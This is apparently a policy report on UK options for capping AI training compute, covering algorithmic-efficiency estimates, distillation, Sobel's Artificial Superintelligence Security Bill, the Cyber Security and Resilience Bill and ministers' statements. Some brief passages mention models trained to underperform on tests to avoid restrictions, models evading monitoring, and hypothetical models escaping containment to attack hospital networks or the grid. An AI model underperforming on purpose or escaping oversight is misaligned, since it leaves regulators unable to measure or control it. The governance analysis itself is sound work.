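The best recent estimate of the training figure is higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho put it at about tenfold a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, training with 10^26 FLOP would achieve after two years what took 10^28 FLOP at the start. At the ends of Ho's range, it would achieve what took 4 × 10^26 or 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

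Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, because developers keep their training compute secret and tests become too easy to compare models over many years. One of his earlier papers assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this assumption alone could mean the true rate is up to nine times slower than estimated. A simpler comparison gives some confidence that the effect is real. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. This implies a rate of two to five times a year.

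Some estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute behind the draft treaty, tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. It estimates that this minimum falls roughly sixtyfold a year, although the author chose the weights for the different levels by judgement. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first, because the follower knows the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a cap that is meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach.

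Ho's central rate implies, oddly, that a 90-day run on Isambard-AI in Bristol at the end of 2028 would match a run of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, which is above Sacks's figure for the leading models. At threefold a year, it would match a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ho's work also gives a good reason to doubt that a cap would decay this fast. Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In one experiment he describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When developers scale up every year, part of the gain that seems to come from new ideas is the growing benefit of old ones. That part would stop under a cap, because developers could not scale up. However, those experiments were tiny compared with a frontier run, and Ho thinks much of the progress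 comes from better training data, which small runs can also use.

A fixed cap would also catch more models over time if developers kept making larger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. McCandlish's statement makes the low scenario look more plausible. If the 2030 projection is roughly right, the cap would affect many more companies than it did at first, including some whose models were years behind the leaders, while allowing capabilities it was meant to prevent.

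### Capability that training compute does not measure

Reinforcement learning has done the most to weaken the link between the size of a model's main training run and what it can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), arguing against an OpenAI proposal to set limits by "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main run and before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a combined measure of general capability and GPT-4o scores 127, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it is the weaker model.

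A compute cap would have the same gap if it counted only the main run. If it also counted reinforcement learning, as McCandlish's figure apparently does, a developer could not avoid it by moving work between the two stages. Compute is also harder to fake than loss. Kaplan warns that a developer could adjust its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as good, whereas running chips for three months necessarily uses electricity throughout. But even a total covering every stage would not show how well the developer had divided its compute between them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had an exceptionally large main run, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

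Kaplan also worries that a narrowly defined compute cap could make the training it doesn't cover more dangerous. If the law limits only the main training run, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend.

A training cap would not limit the computation used to run a finished model. A user can let the model work on a problem for longer, or have it try many answers and keep the best. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this often costs less than more reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve with enough attempts. The same article says that reinforcement learning can also make a model capable of tasks that it could not have solved with any amount of extra time. A training cap could still hold back those abilities. The user also has to pay again for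 each problem, which limits what a small group can do, though the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

Distillation lets a developer get much of the benefit of a large run without repeating it. In an early example that Ho cites, researchers trained DistilBERT with 3% of the compute used for BERT, and it kept 97% of BERT's capability. If a similar ratio held today, a company could distil a 10^27 FLOP model from abroad with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in Britain. The ratio is an unreliable guide to today's models, since BERT was a small model from 2018. But developers with little compute are staying close to the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have been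 only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. Distillation is probably one of several reasons the gap is so small.

These objections are serious, but compute still matters. With any given set of methods, more compute produces a better model, and McCandlish himself calls compute an essential foundation of AI research. Nesov made a similar point to forum users who feared that his figure had ruined the case for compute treaties. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP still takes 10^26, which is a large run by any country's standards. The value of a cap depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

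### Lowering the cap and testing models

A regulator could lower the cap every year to offset better methods, but a schedule fixed in advance would almost certainly be wrong because the rate of progress is so uncertain. To hold capability steady, a cap that started at 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years if methods improved threefold a year, or to 10^24 if they improved tenfold. Across the whole of Ho's range, the right cap after two years is between 4 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^25.

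A cap also gets harder to enforce as it falls. At 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer could break the law in about ten weeks with sixteen H100s, which would fit in a small room and be too few to spot by satellite or from their power use. The policy works best while dangerous models need enormous sites, and better methods gradually shrink the sites they need. For supporters this is a reason to act early and use the time to make AI safe, but it also counts against any plan that relies on a training cap for decades.

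Capability tests would catch capable models trained efficiently enough to stay under the compute limit. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as a measure and add three others: a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers divide their compute, which would show a regulator the experiments that a limit on single training runs misses.

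A regulator can test a model only once some version of it exists. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test, or to do badly if a high score would bring restrictions. The sensible approach is to use compute to decide which training runs need permission, and test results to decide where to set the limit the following year. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP proved to have a dangerous ability, the regulator could lower the cap for everyone else, but it would need a separate power to restrict the model already built.

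## What UK law and the bills before Parliament would allow

No British authority has a legal power designed for refusing permission for a training run or restricting a model that turns out to be dangerous, although a few general laws could be stretched to cover an extreme case. Parliament has two relevant bills before it. One would ban superintelligence and has almost no chance of passing. The other deals with cyber security and is close to becoming law.

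### Powers already in force

Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer of January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, that a range of existing rules apply to the technology. Most of them govern how AI is used. Equality law, for example, applies when an employer uses a model to choose staff. No rule in force limits the size of a training run or requires developers to tell the government about one.

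Data protection law has come closest to stopping training in practice. The regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, including for training. In June 2024 Meta postponed plans to train its models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the regulator raised concerns, then went ahead with modified plans a few months later. An order to stop using personal data would not limit compute, however, because a developer could remove that data and do just as much computation without it.

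The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers their widest emergency power. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and the need is urgent, they can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including prohibiting an activity. If ministers believed that a model in training was about to cause deaths or cut off the electricity supply, they could probably order the data centre to stop. But the regulations expire after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do. Ministers can make new ones only if an emergency is still happening or about to happen, so the Act could not support a permanent limit against a danger that might arise years later. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

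The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a takeover, or attach conditions to it, if it threatens national security. If a foreign company bought a London AI laboratory, ministers could in principle make the sale conditional on limits to what the laboratory trained. The Act would not cover a laboratory that bought more chips without changing owners. A minister can also refuse planning permission for a new data centre, but only for planning reasons, and permission normally covers the building rather than the programs that run inside it.

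A company that started a 10^26 FLOP training run in a British data centre tomorrow would not have to tell anyone. If ministers found out and were worried, they could do little except ask the company to stop, unless they had evidence of an imminent emergency.

### Alex Sobel's bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would go much further. Sobel, a Labour backbencher, presented it as a private member's bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had published the text on 7 September. An MP can revise a bill's wording before Parliament prints it for debate, so the printed bill may differ from ControlAI's draft.

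The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether the House reached it that day. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that they kept to that position after more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The bill still matters because it is the most detailed attempt so far to write controls on AI compute into British law.

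ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* relies on what a system can do rather than on a numerical cap on training compute. The group's brief for lawmakers, by contrast, proposes licences for training above 10^25 FLOP. The bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It treats compute as something to monitor and, if necessary, switch off.

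Section 4 requires the home secretary to make regulations that name compute as a "precursor resource", meaning an essential input to superintelligence. It defines compute as the capacity to perform operations on AI chips, which is a speed rather than a total number of operations. To check compliance with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, an inspector would also need to know how long the chips had run and what they were used for.

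Section 12 would provide some of that information. The home secretary could designate companies that supply or control AI compute in the UK, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national total. Each would keep a register of its customers, how much compute they received and, as far as the company knew, what they wanted it for. It would also periodically report its total capacity and the share that went to each large customer. Any provider, designated or not, would have to tell the home secretary if it suspected that a customer was using its chips to commit an offence under the Act.

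Britain has no register of AI chips, so these reports would help establish how much frontier training takes place there. They would show least about a developer that trains on its own chips. It would have to report its capacity but not how it divided its chips between training and other work, because the register covers only compute that a company makes available to others.

Inspectors could look into that under section 25. They could enter business premises, demand records, and operate and test any AI system they found. They could also forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping a copy of them, which would make it harder to train a model to pass.

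### How a minister could halt or limit compute

Section 26 would let the home secretary stop a training run with a suspension notice. The minister would need to reasonably believe that a person has broken the Act, or is likely to, and that carrying on would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice could order the person to stop an activity or the use of particular equipment or compute. The section sets no maximum length for a notice and creates no special right of appeal, although a developer could ask a court to decide whether the minister had acted lawfully.

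The home secretary can give an emergency direction under section 29 even if no one has broken the law. The home secretary must believe that a dangerous ability in the recipient's AI system has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security. The bill lists four such abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. A direction lasts for up to six months. The home secretary can renew it any number of times without a vote in Parliament, but must first review it and give Parliament a statement of reasons. Anyone who disobeys a direction faces up to two years in prison.

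A suspension notice can only require someone to stop using compute, whereas an emergency direction can also require them to "restrict" its use, so it could set a numerical limit. For example, the home secretary could forbid a London developer to train on more than 1,000 H100s for six months. At half their top speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the order would work as a cap just below 10^25 FLOP. It would apply only to that developer, because the home secretary would need evidence about each company's own models, so a rival with a less dangerous model could continue training on ten times as many chips.

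Section 13 might allow a general cap on training compute. It requires the home secretary to make regulations on the precautions developers must take to avoid material improvements in the four abilities. It lists some precautions, such as filtering the training data, but allows others, and the home secretary could argue that a compute cap is one. The home secretary would first have to explain to Parliament how the cap would reduce the risk and why it restricted no more than necessary. The second point would be hard to show, since small models can be dangerous and many large ones are harmless. The regulations would then take effect unless either House voted to reject them, so Britain could in theory acquire a cap without a parliamentary vote. But a court might well decide that such a drastic measure needed clearer authority from Parliament.

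The bill's criminal offences might make a cap largely redundant. Section 7 makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop superintelligence or help develop it. Work designed to materially improve one of the four abilities counts as helping. Section 14 forbids using AI systems to carry out AI research with substantial autonomy, at any scale. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also normally have to order the model destroyed.

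These offences are stricter than a compute cap for some developers and looser for others. A company that used 10^24 FLOP to make a model better at hacking could be committing a crime, while one that used a thousand times as much compute to train a weather model would not be. The offences match the danger better than a FLOP limit does, but developers would often not know whether a project was legal until after training.

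### Training abroad under Sobel's bill

Section 38 limits the offences to activities in the UK, including any activity for which a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. It would probably cover a company whose London researchers ran its training in Texas, even through an American subsidiary. The company could avoid the offences by moving those researchers abroad, because the section exempts activities carried out wholly outside the UK. A Californian company with no staff in the UK could train any system, although it could not then operate a superintelligent one in the UK.

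An earlier idea was broader. In December 2024 the government was still preparing a bill on frontier AI, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts to advise on it. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group favoured a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. The group meant it as a backstop for emergencies, and wanted Britain to rely on assurances from foreign regulators where it could. Such a clause would give ministers a legal claim over training in Texas, but they would need American help to enforce it.

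ControlAI's bill deals with foreign training mainly through diplomacy. Section 32 requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which should include monitoring and restricting compute. Another section requires a ministerial meeting on the subject at least once every six months. But the British law would come into force three months after royal assent, so ministers could not delay it until the United States and China had accepted similar limits.

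The bill also contains a wrong cross-reference. Section 20 sets a fine for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Subsection (7) only covers when the home secretary is to review an assessment. Read literally, the bill has no penalty for ignoring the precautions. Government lawyers could fix such mistakes quickly if ministers took up the bill.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

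The government has its own bill that could affect AI developers. It would update 2018 regulations that require essential services, such as energy and water suppliers, to protect their computer networks. According to the minister's outline in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the bill would bring data centres under those regulations, let regulators designate suppliers as critical to a sector, and let ministers add new sectors. UK Parliament's timetable shows that the Lords gave the bill its third reading on 2 November 2026 and the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. The bill is not yet law and is due back in the Lords on 7 December.

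The bill would also let ministers give directions, on national security grounds, to the organisations it regulates. In February a minister described this power as a backstop for protecting critical services when the ordinary duties are not enough, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). If a model in training at a British data centre escaped and attacked a hospital's network, an order to disconnect the machines would seem to fit that purpose. It would be much harder to justify stopping a training run merely because it was very large, since nothing would yet have gone wrong at any essential service.

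Sobel's amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have allowed regulations giving ministers an explicit power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The amendment's eleven other sponsors were from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, except for one independent.

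The amendment would have done little to limit training. Its power would have applied only if the AI system behind the emergency was already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services, and a model still in training is normally available to neither. If an unreleased model had escaped from a test and attacked the electricity grid, the power might not have applied. But once a released model had caused an emergency, ministers could have shut down the whole data centre, including any training there.

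Some of its other provisions would have helped enforce a cap. It would have required regulations obliging operators of data centres used for training to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. If an operator failed to comply, ministers could have gained the power to close the site or turn off its systems. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

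Sobel proposed the amendment for the Commons report stage on 16 June. It evidently failed, because peers were still calling for an AI "kill switch" in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The votes that day also show how easily a government majority can defeat amendments. MPs rejected a milder proposal, for a published strategy on the risks of relying on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

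It was unclear at that stage whether the bill applied directly to AI models. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding AI products and services to the bill's definition of a digital service. According to an explanatory note in the UK Parliament list of amendments, this was a way to find out whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents.

### The government's October clause

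Ministers then moved closer to regulating AI companies. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was considering how the bill could better protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples included reporting near misses and properly investigating AI incidents. A week later the government proposed a new clause.

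According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, a proposed clause is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to test their own models and impose sanctions if they refused. Smith criticises the clause, complaining that it came too late for Parliament to examine it properly.

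The bill could cover a foreign developer that has no office in Britain. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. This could bring in many of the developers that sell in Britain, because a popular model will soon have customers of that kind. But a company could train an enormous new model abroad and stay outside these rules until a regulated British organisation began to use it, unless the company was already a critical supplier because of an older model.

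The clause probably could not support a compute cap. Neither account of it mentions a power to limit how much computation a developer may use. The widest purpose in Telecompaper's summary is preventing another incident, and regulations made for that purpose might require a particular developer to pause training or move it to an isolated network after a serious breach. A ceiling for every developer, including those whose models had caused no incident, would go well beyond that purpose. Courts can strike down regulations that exceed the purpose of the authorising Act, and a company facing the loss of a model worth billions of pounds would have a strong reason to sue.

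The powers of inspection could still help enforce a later cap. The AI Security Institute currently sees unreleased models only if developers agree. If inspectors could compel a developer to open its records, they might also learn how much compute it had used and where. That depends largely on regulations still to come. Peers have objected to how much the bill leaves to ministers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones to remove a power to change, by regulations, how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny a code of practice needs.

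Smith's other objection is that regulation could slow British access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The higher European figure supports her argument only weakly, because Britain had no law on frontier AI and so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its 7%.

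### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would go further than the October clause. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and recommends how to fill each. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. One member, Chris Bloore, sponsored Sobel's shutdown amendment.

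Two of the gaps are directly relevant to a cap. The fourth is a lack of sufficient controls on training, containment, and how developers use a model inside the company before its release. Because the committee groups these together, it seems to be asking for conditions on how developers train and handle a model, such as keeping it in an isolated network, rather than a limit on how much compute they use. The seventh is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. Such a power would let the government take a dangerous model out of use but would not by itself stop anyone from training another.

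In its summary, the committee proposes five approaches that should work together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The summary does not mention compute, which strongly suggests that the committee did not recommend a compute cap, since a cap would have been the most controversial proposal in the report.

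The legal duty to prevent harm could still restrict some training. A regulator might forbid a developer to continue if it could not show that it could contain the model, whether the run used 10^24 FLOP or 10^27. Supporters of a cap might find that more useful in Britain than a FLOP limit that no British project would reach. If the developer had to prove that training was safe, the duty could stop a project for months. If the regulator had to prove danger, it would often have to wait until the model existed.

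The government does not have to accept any of this, although by convention it replies to a select committee within two months. The committee is also asking for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Supporters of a cap could use that inquiry to argue for an international compute limit.

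## What UK governments have said and done, 2023 to 2026

Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models more than two years before the committee called for new laws. Labour has not introduced a bill to create them. Ministers have given several explanations, but they may have other reasons.

### The promised frontier AI law

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. He argued that it made little sense to write laws for something the government did not yet fully understand. In the meantime his government relied on AISI's voluntary tests. Tech Monitor called this approach to legislation hands-off, but reported that a House of Lords committee thought the government was too concerned with safety and might hold back British companies.

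In 2024 the Commons science committee drew attention to reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before their release, although developers had voluntarily agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

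Labour won the election that July with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two weeks later, the new government repeated the promise in vaguer terms in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. It said it would "establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers, as quoted in *Decoding the UK’s AI Ambitions* (2025), a briefing by the law firm BCLP. The list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

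For a while the promise became more specific. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that ministers, replying to Clark's committee, agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, and planned to give AISI a basis in law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said that the government was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

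In BCLP's view, progress on the bill appeared to have stalled by January 2025. The government had just accepted all 50 recommendations of a plan to expand the AI industry, including a target to increase public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, but had set no date for the bill. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least another year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright. A year later the Conservative peer Lord Holmes was still asking ministers about the case for an AI bill, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

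Meanwhile, ministers had begun to argue that a general AI law was unnecessary. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan said the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. A month later, an MP asked him to move beyond voluntary commitments because advanced AI might threaten human survival. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), began with the existing rules on how people use AI and the new powers over chatbots. Regulation at the point of use would not include a training cap, which applies before there is a model to use. But "vast majority" leaves room for an exception, and Labour's manifesto had promised one for the most powerful models.

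Narayan gave MPs and peers a fuller explanation in February 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said he had not seen any single study of the gaps in AI law of the kind MPs had asked for in 2023. His department instead looked for particular harms, such as those from chatbots outside the online safety rules, and dealt with them one at a time. When Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain approves medicines before they go on sale but has no such system for AI, he replied that AI was more like the internet. He said regulators would mostly check compliance after release, while AISI worked with developers beforehand.

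That approach is reasonable for harms that a regulator can notice and correct, such as a biased recruitment tool, but much less suitable for a model that might escape its developer's control, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. Narayan also welcomed what he described as a shift in international discussion from abstract, long-term questions to harms people were already experiencing. Eight months later he told the public that humanity was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

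### Burnham's new approach

Keir Starmer, who became prime minister after the 2024 election, planned to make testing compulsory, but the Guardian reported in September 2026 that the plan had lapsed. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by then. The change of leader may have ended the plan, although Starmer's government had already gone two years without producing the bill it promised.

Burnham also abolished the science and technology department, which had been responsible for that bill. The business department took over innovation and science. Narayan's main AI announcements that autumn came from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Narayan gained a seat in cabinet, and a new AI taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to Burnham. These changes gave AI a higher status in government but left it unclear who was responsible for the old promise. Reynolds, who has spoken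 most firmly against a new law, is the minister responsible for business and trade.

Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." But he added that no country could deal with the risks alone, partly because anyone can download some of the most capable models.

Burnham sounded more alarmed when he appeared before a committee of MPs on 30 November. He read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though AISI was "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham said some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene.

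He proposed four principles. People should stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, should check whether developers are managing those risks. AI should benefit people and be kept from those who would misuse it.

These principles are a starting point for negotiations during Britain's G20 presidency, in which the government hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end. The principle of independent checks could lead to compulsory testing, but his business secretary rejected such testing six days after the hearing.

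### Why ministers would not ban superintelligence

Ministers refused to back Sobel's bill, and at the Labour Party conference Narayan gave some reasons for not legislating. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

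Britain lacks the data centres for superintelligence today, but the government is trying to attract more, so the shortage cannot take the place of a permanent ban. Even if ministers expect Britain never to have enough computing power for superintelligence, the country would lose little by banning it.

The copyright argument is weaker. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may lawfully train on material they own or have permission to use. If they copy other people's work without permission, its owners can sue, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright law, like data protection law, would limit the data used for training but not the compute, even if it were strictly enforced.

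Copyright also gives developers a reason to train abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of the case.

### Reynolds's objections to a British law

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent researchers to test advanced models before their release. Business Quarter reports that she compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. In February, Narayan had rejected the checks on medicines as an example to follow. Reynolds gave his answer the day after Metreweli's call, on the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*.

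Reynolds said that if Britain passed a law, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, drawing on reports by the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian). Britain might then lack the tools it needs to defend itself against dangerous AI. He also said that no single country could pass such a law, because much of the race was between the United States and China, and that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

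A single country can pass a law on testing. Reynolds presumably meant that such a law would not slow the American and Chinese developers, and he is probably right. That is a good argument against a British cap intended to slow the race, but a weaker one against testing, which can give hospitals and banks useful warnings about a model even if its developer never slows down.

Britain has at least one major AI company to regulate, Google DeepMind, where many of the Gemini teams work, as Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He therefore went too far in saying that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

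Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the government's October clause, which, according to Smith, would let ministers inspect foreign AI companies and make them test their models. The clause is mainly meant to prevent repeated cyber incidents, whereas a testing law could delay every new model. But if ministers think they can inspect American developers without losing access to their products, they need to explain why a short test before release would put that access at much greater risk.

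### Whether rules keep models out

Developers have sometimes kept models out of a country because of its rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) described three cases where a company had delayed an AI product or feature in the EU. Apple's delay was linked to a competition law, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to data protection law. The firm expected such delays to be short.

The best evidence on how often this happens is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the source of Smith's figures of 7% for the UK and 11% for the EU. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, so the UK figure represents about 26 models. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the UK and EU to regulation.

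The main cause of the delays was data protection law, especially rules on training with personal data. The report found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on a general measure of capability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use it in their own products at the same time as Americans. Delays also became less common, and no model released to the public in the first five months of 2026 was delayed.

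So the risk Reynolds identified is real but has so far been modest. The report's evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers a period before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. Companies may react more strongly to a rule once a regulator can fine them for breaking it. Much would also depend on how long a British test took. If it delayed a launch by three weeks, a developer would lose three weeks of sales in Britain, which is less than it would lose by not launching there at all.

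A cap on the training compute of models sold in Britain would be much more likely than data protection law to keep models out. A developer can often solve a data protection problem by changing a feature or waiting for guidance, but it cannot reduce the compute it has already used to train a model. Reynolds's access argument is therefore stronger against this kind of cap than against compulsory testing, the policy he was discussing.

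This argument is weaker against a cap that covers only training in Britain, because the country would then lose access only if the companies or the American government retaliated.

Avoiding regulation does not guarantee access either. In 2026 American export controls caused Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the version of its Mythos model it had offered to selected organisations. The report suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to Europe's access than European regulation. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that a committee of MPs responded to the restrictions by warning against relying on allies for such important technology.

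### What AISI could lose

Officials also fear, more specifically, that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin repeats. AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, and its work depends on help from developers that would be hard to require by law. A willing developer can lend AISI its engineers, remove a model's safeguards for a test, or show it a version that will never go on sale. A developer that expects the results to delay its product may provide only what the law requires, after its lawyers have checked it.

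A British law would also be weakest before a model's release, when AISI's access is most valuable. Parliament can keep an untested model off the British market, but it would struggle to make a Californian company show AISI a model not yet offered in Britain. Losing this early access could leave ministers less informed than they are now. AISI has little to bargain with. Business Quarter reports Metreweli's figures of £80 million a year for AISI and more than £2 trillion for AI worldwide, about 25,000 times as much.

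However, voluntary access is already insecure. In February Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI's access was unmatched in the world and that he saw no reason to change how the institute was set up. In October he told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the American government to "retain access". He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had needed to negotiate for this access even though Britain had no law for developers to object to.

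The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that goodwill does not guarantee that developers will report incidents, or act when AISI considers a model more dangerous than they do. As an example of the limits of openness, Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, told Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI.

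Parliament could reduce the risk by giving enforcement to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to work with developers as it does now. A law could set a minimum level of access for models on sale in Britain, while AISI continued to negotiate for more. The officials the Guardian quoted evidently doubt that developers would respect the distinction. They may be right about the first year or two, when companies would want to discourage other countries from copying Britain. Over a longer period, it seems riskier to rely on access that developers can withdraw at any time.

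### Byrne's reply

According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about the law. Britain sets safety standards for imported cars and medicines without controlling the factories that make them, and could do the same for AI.

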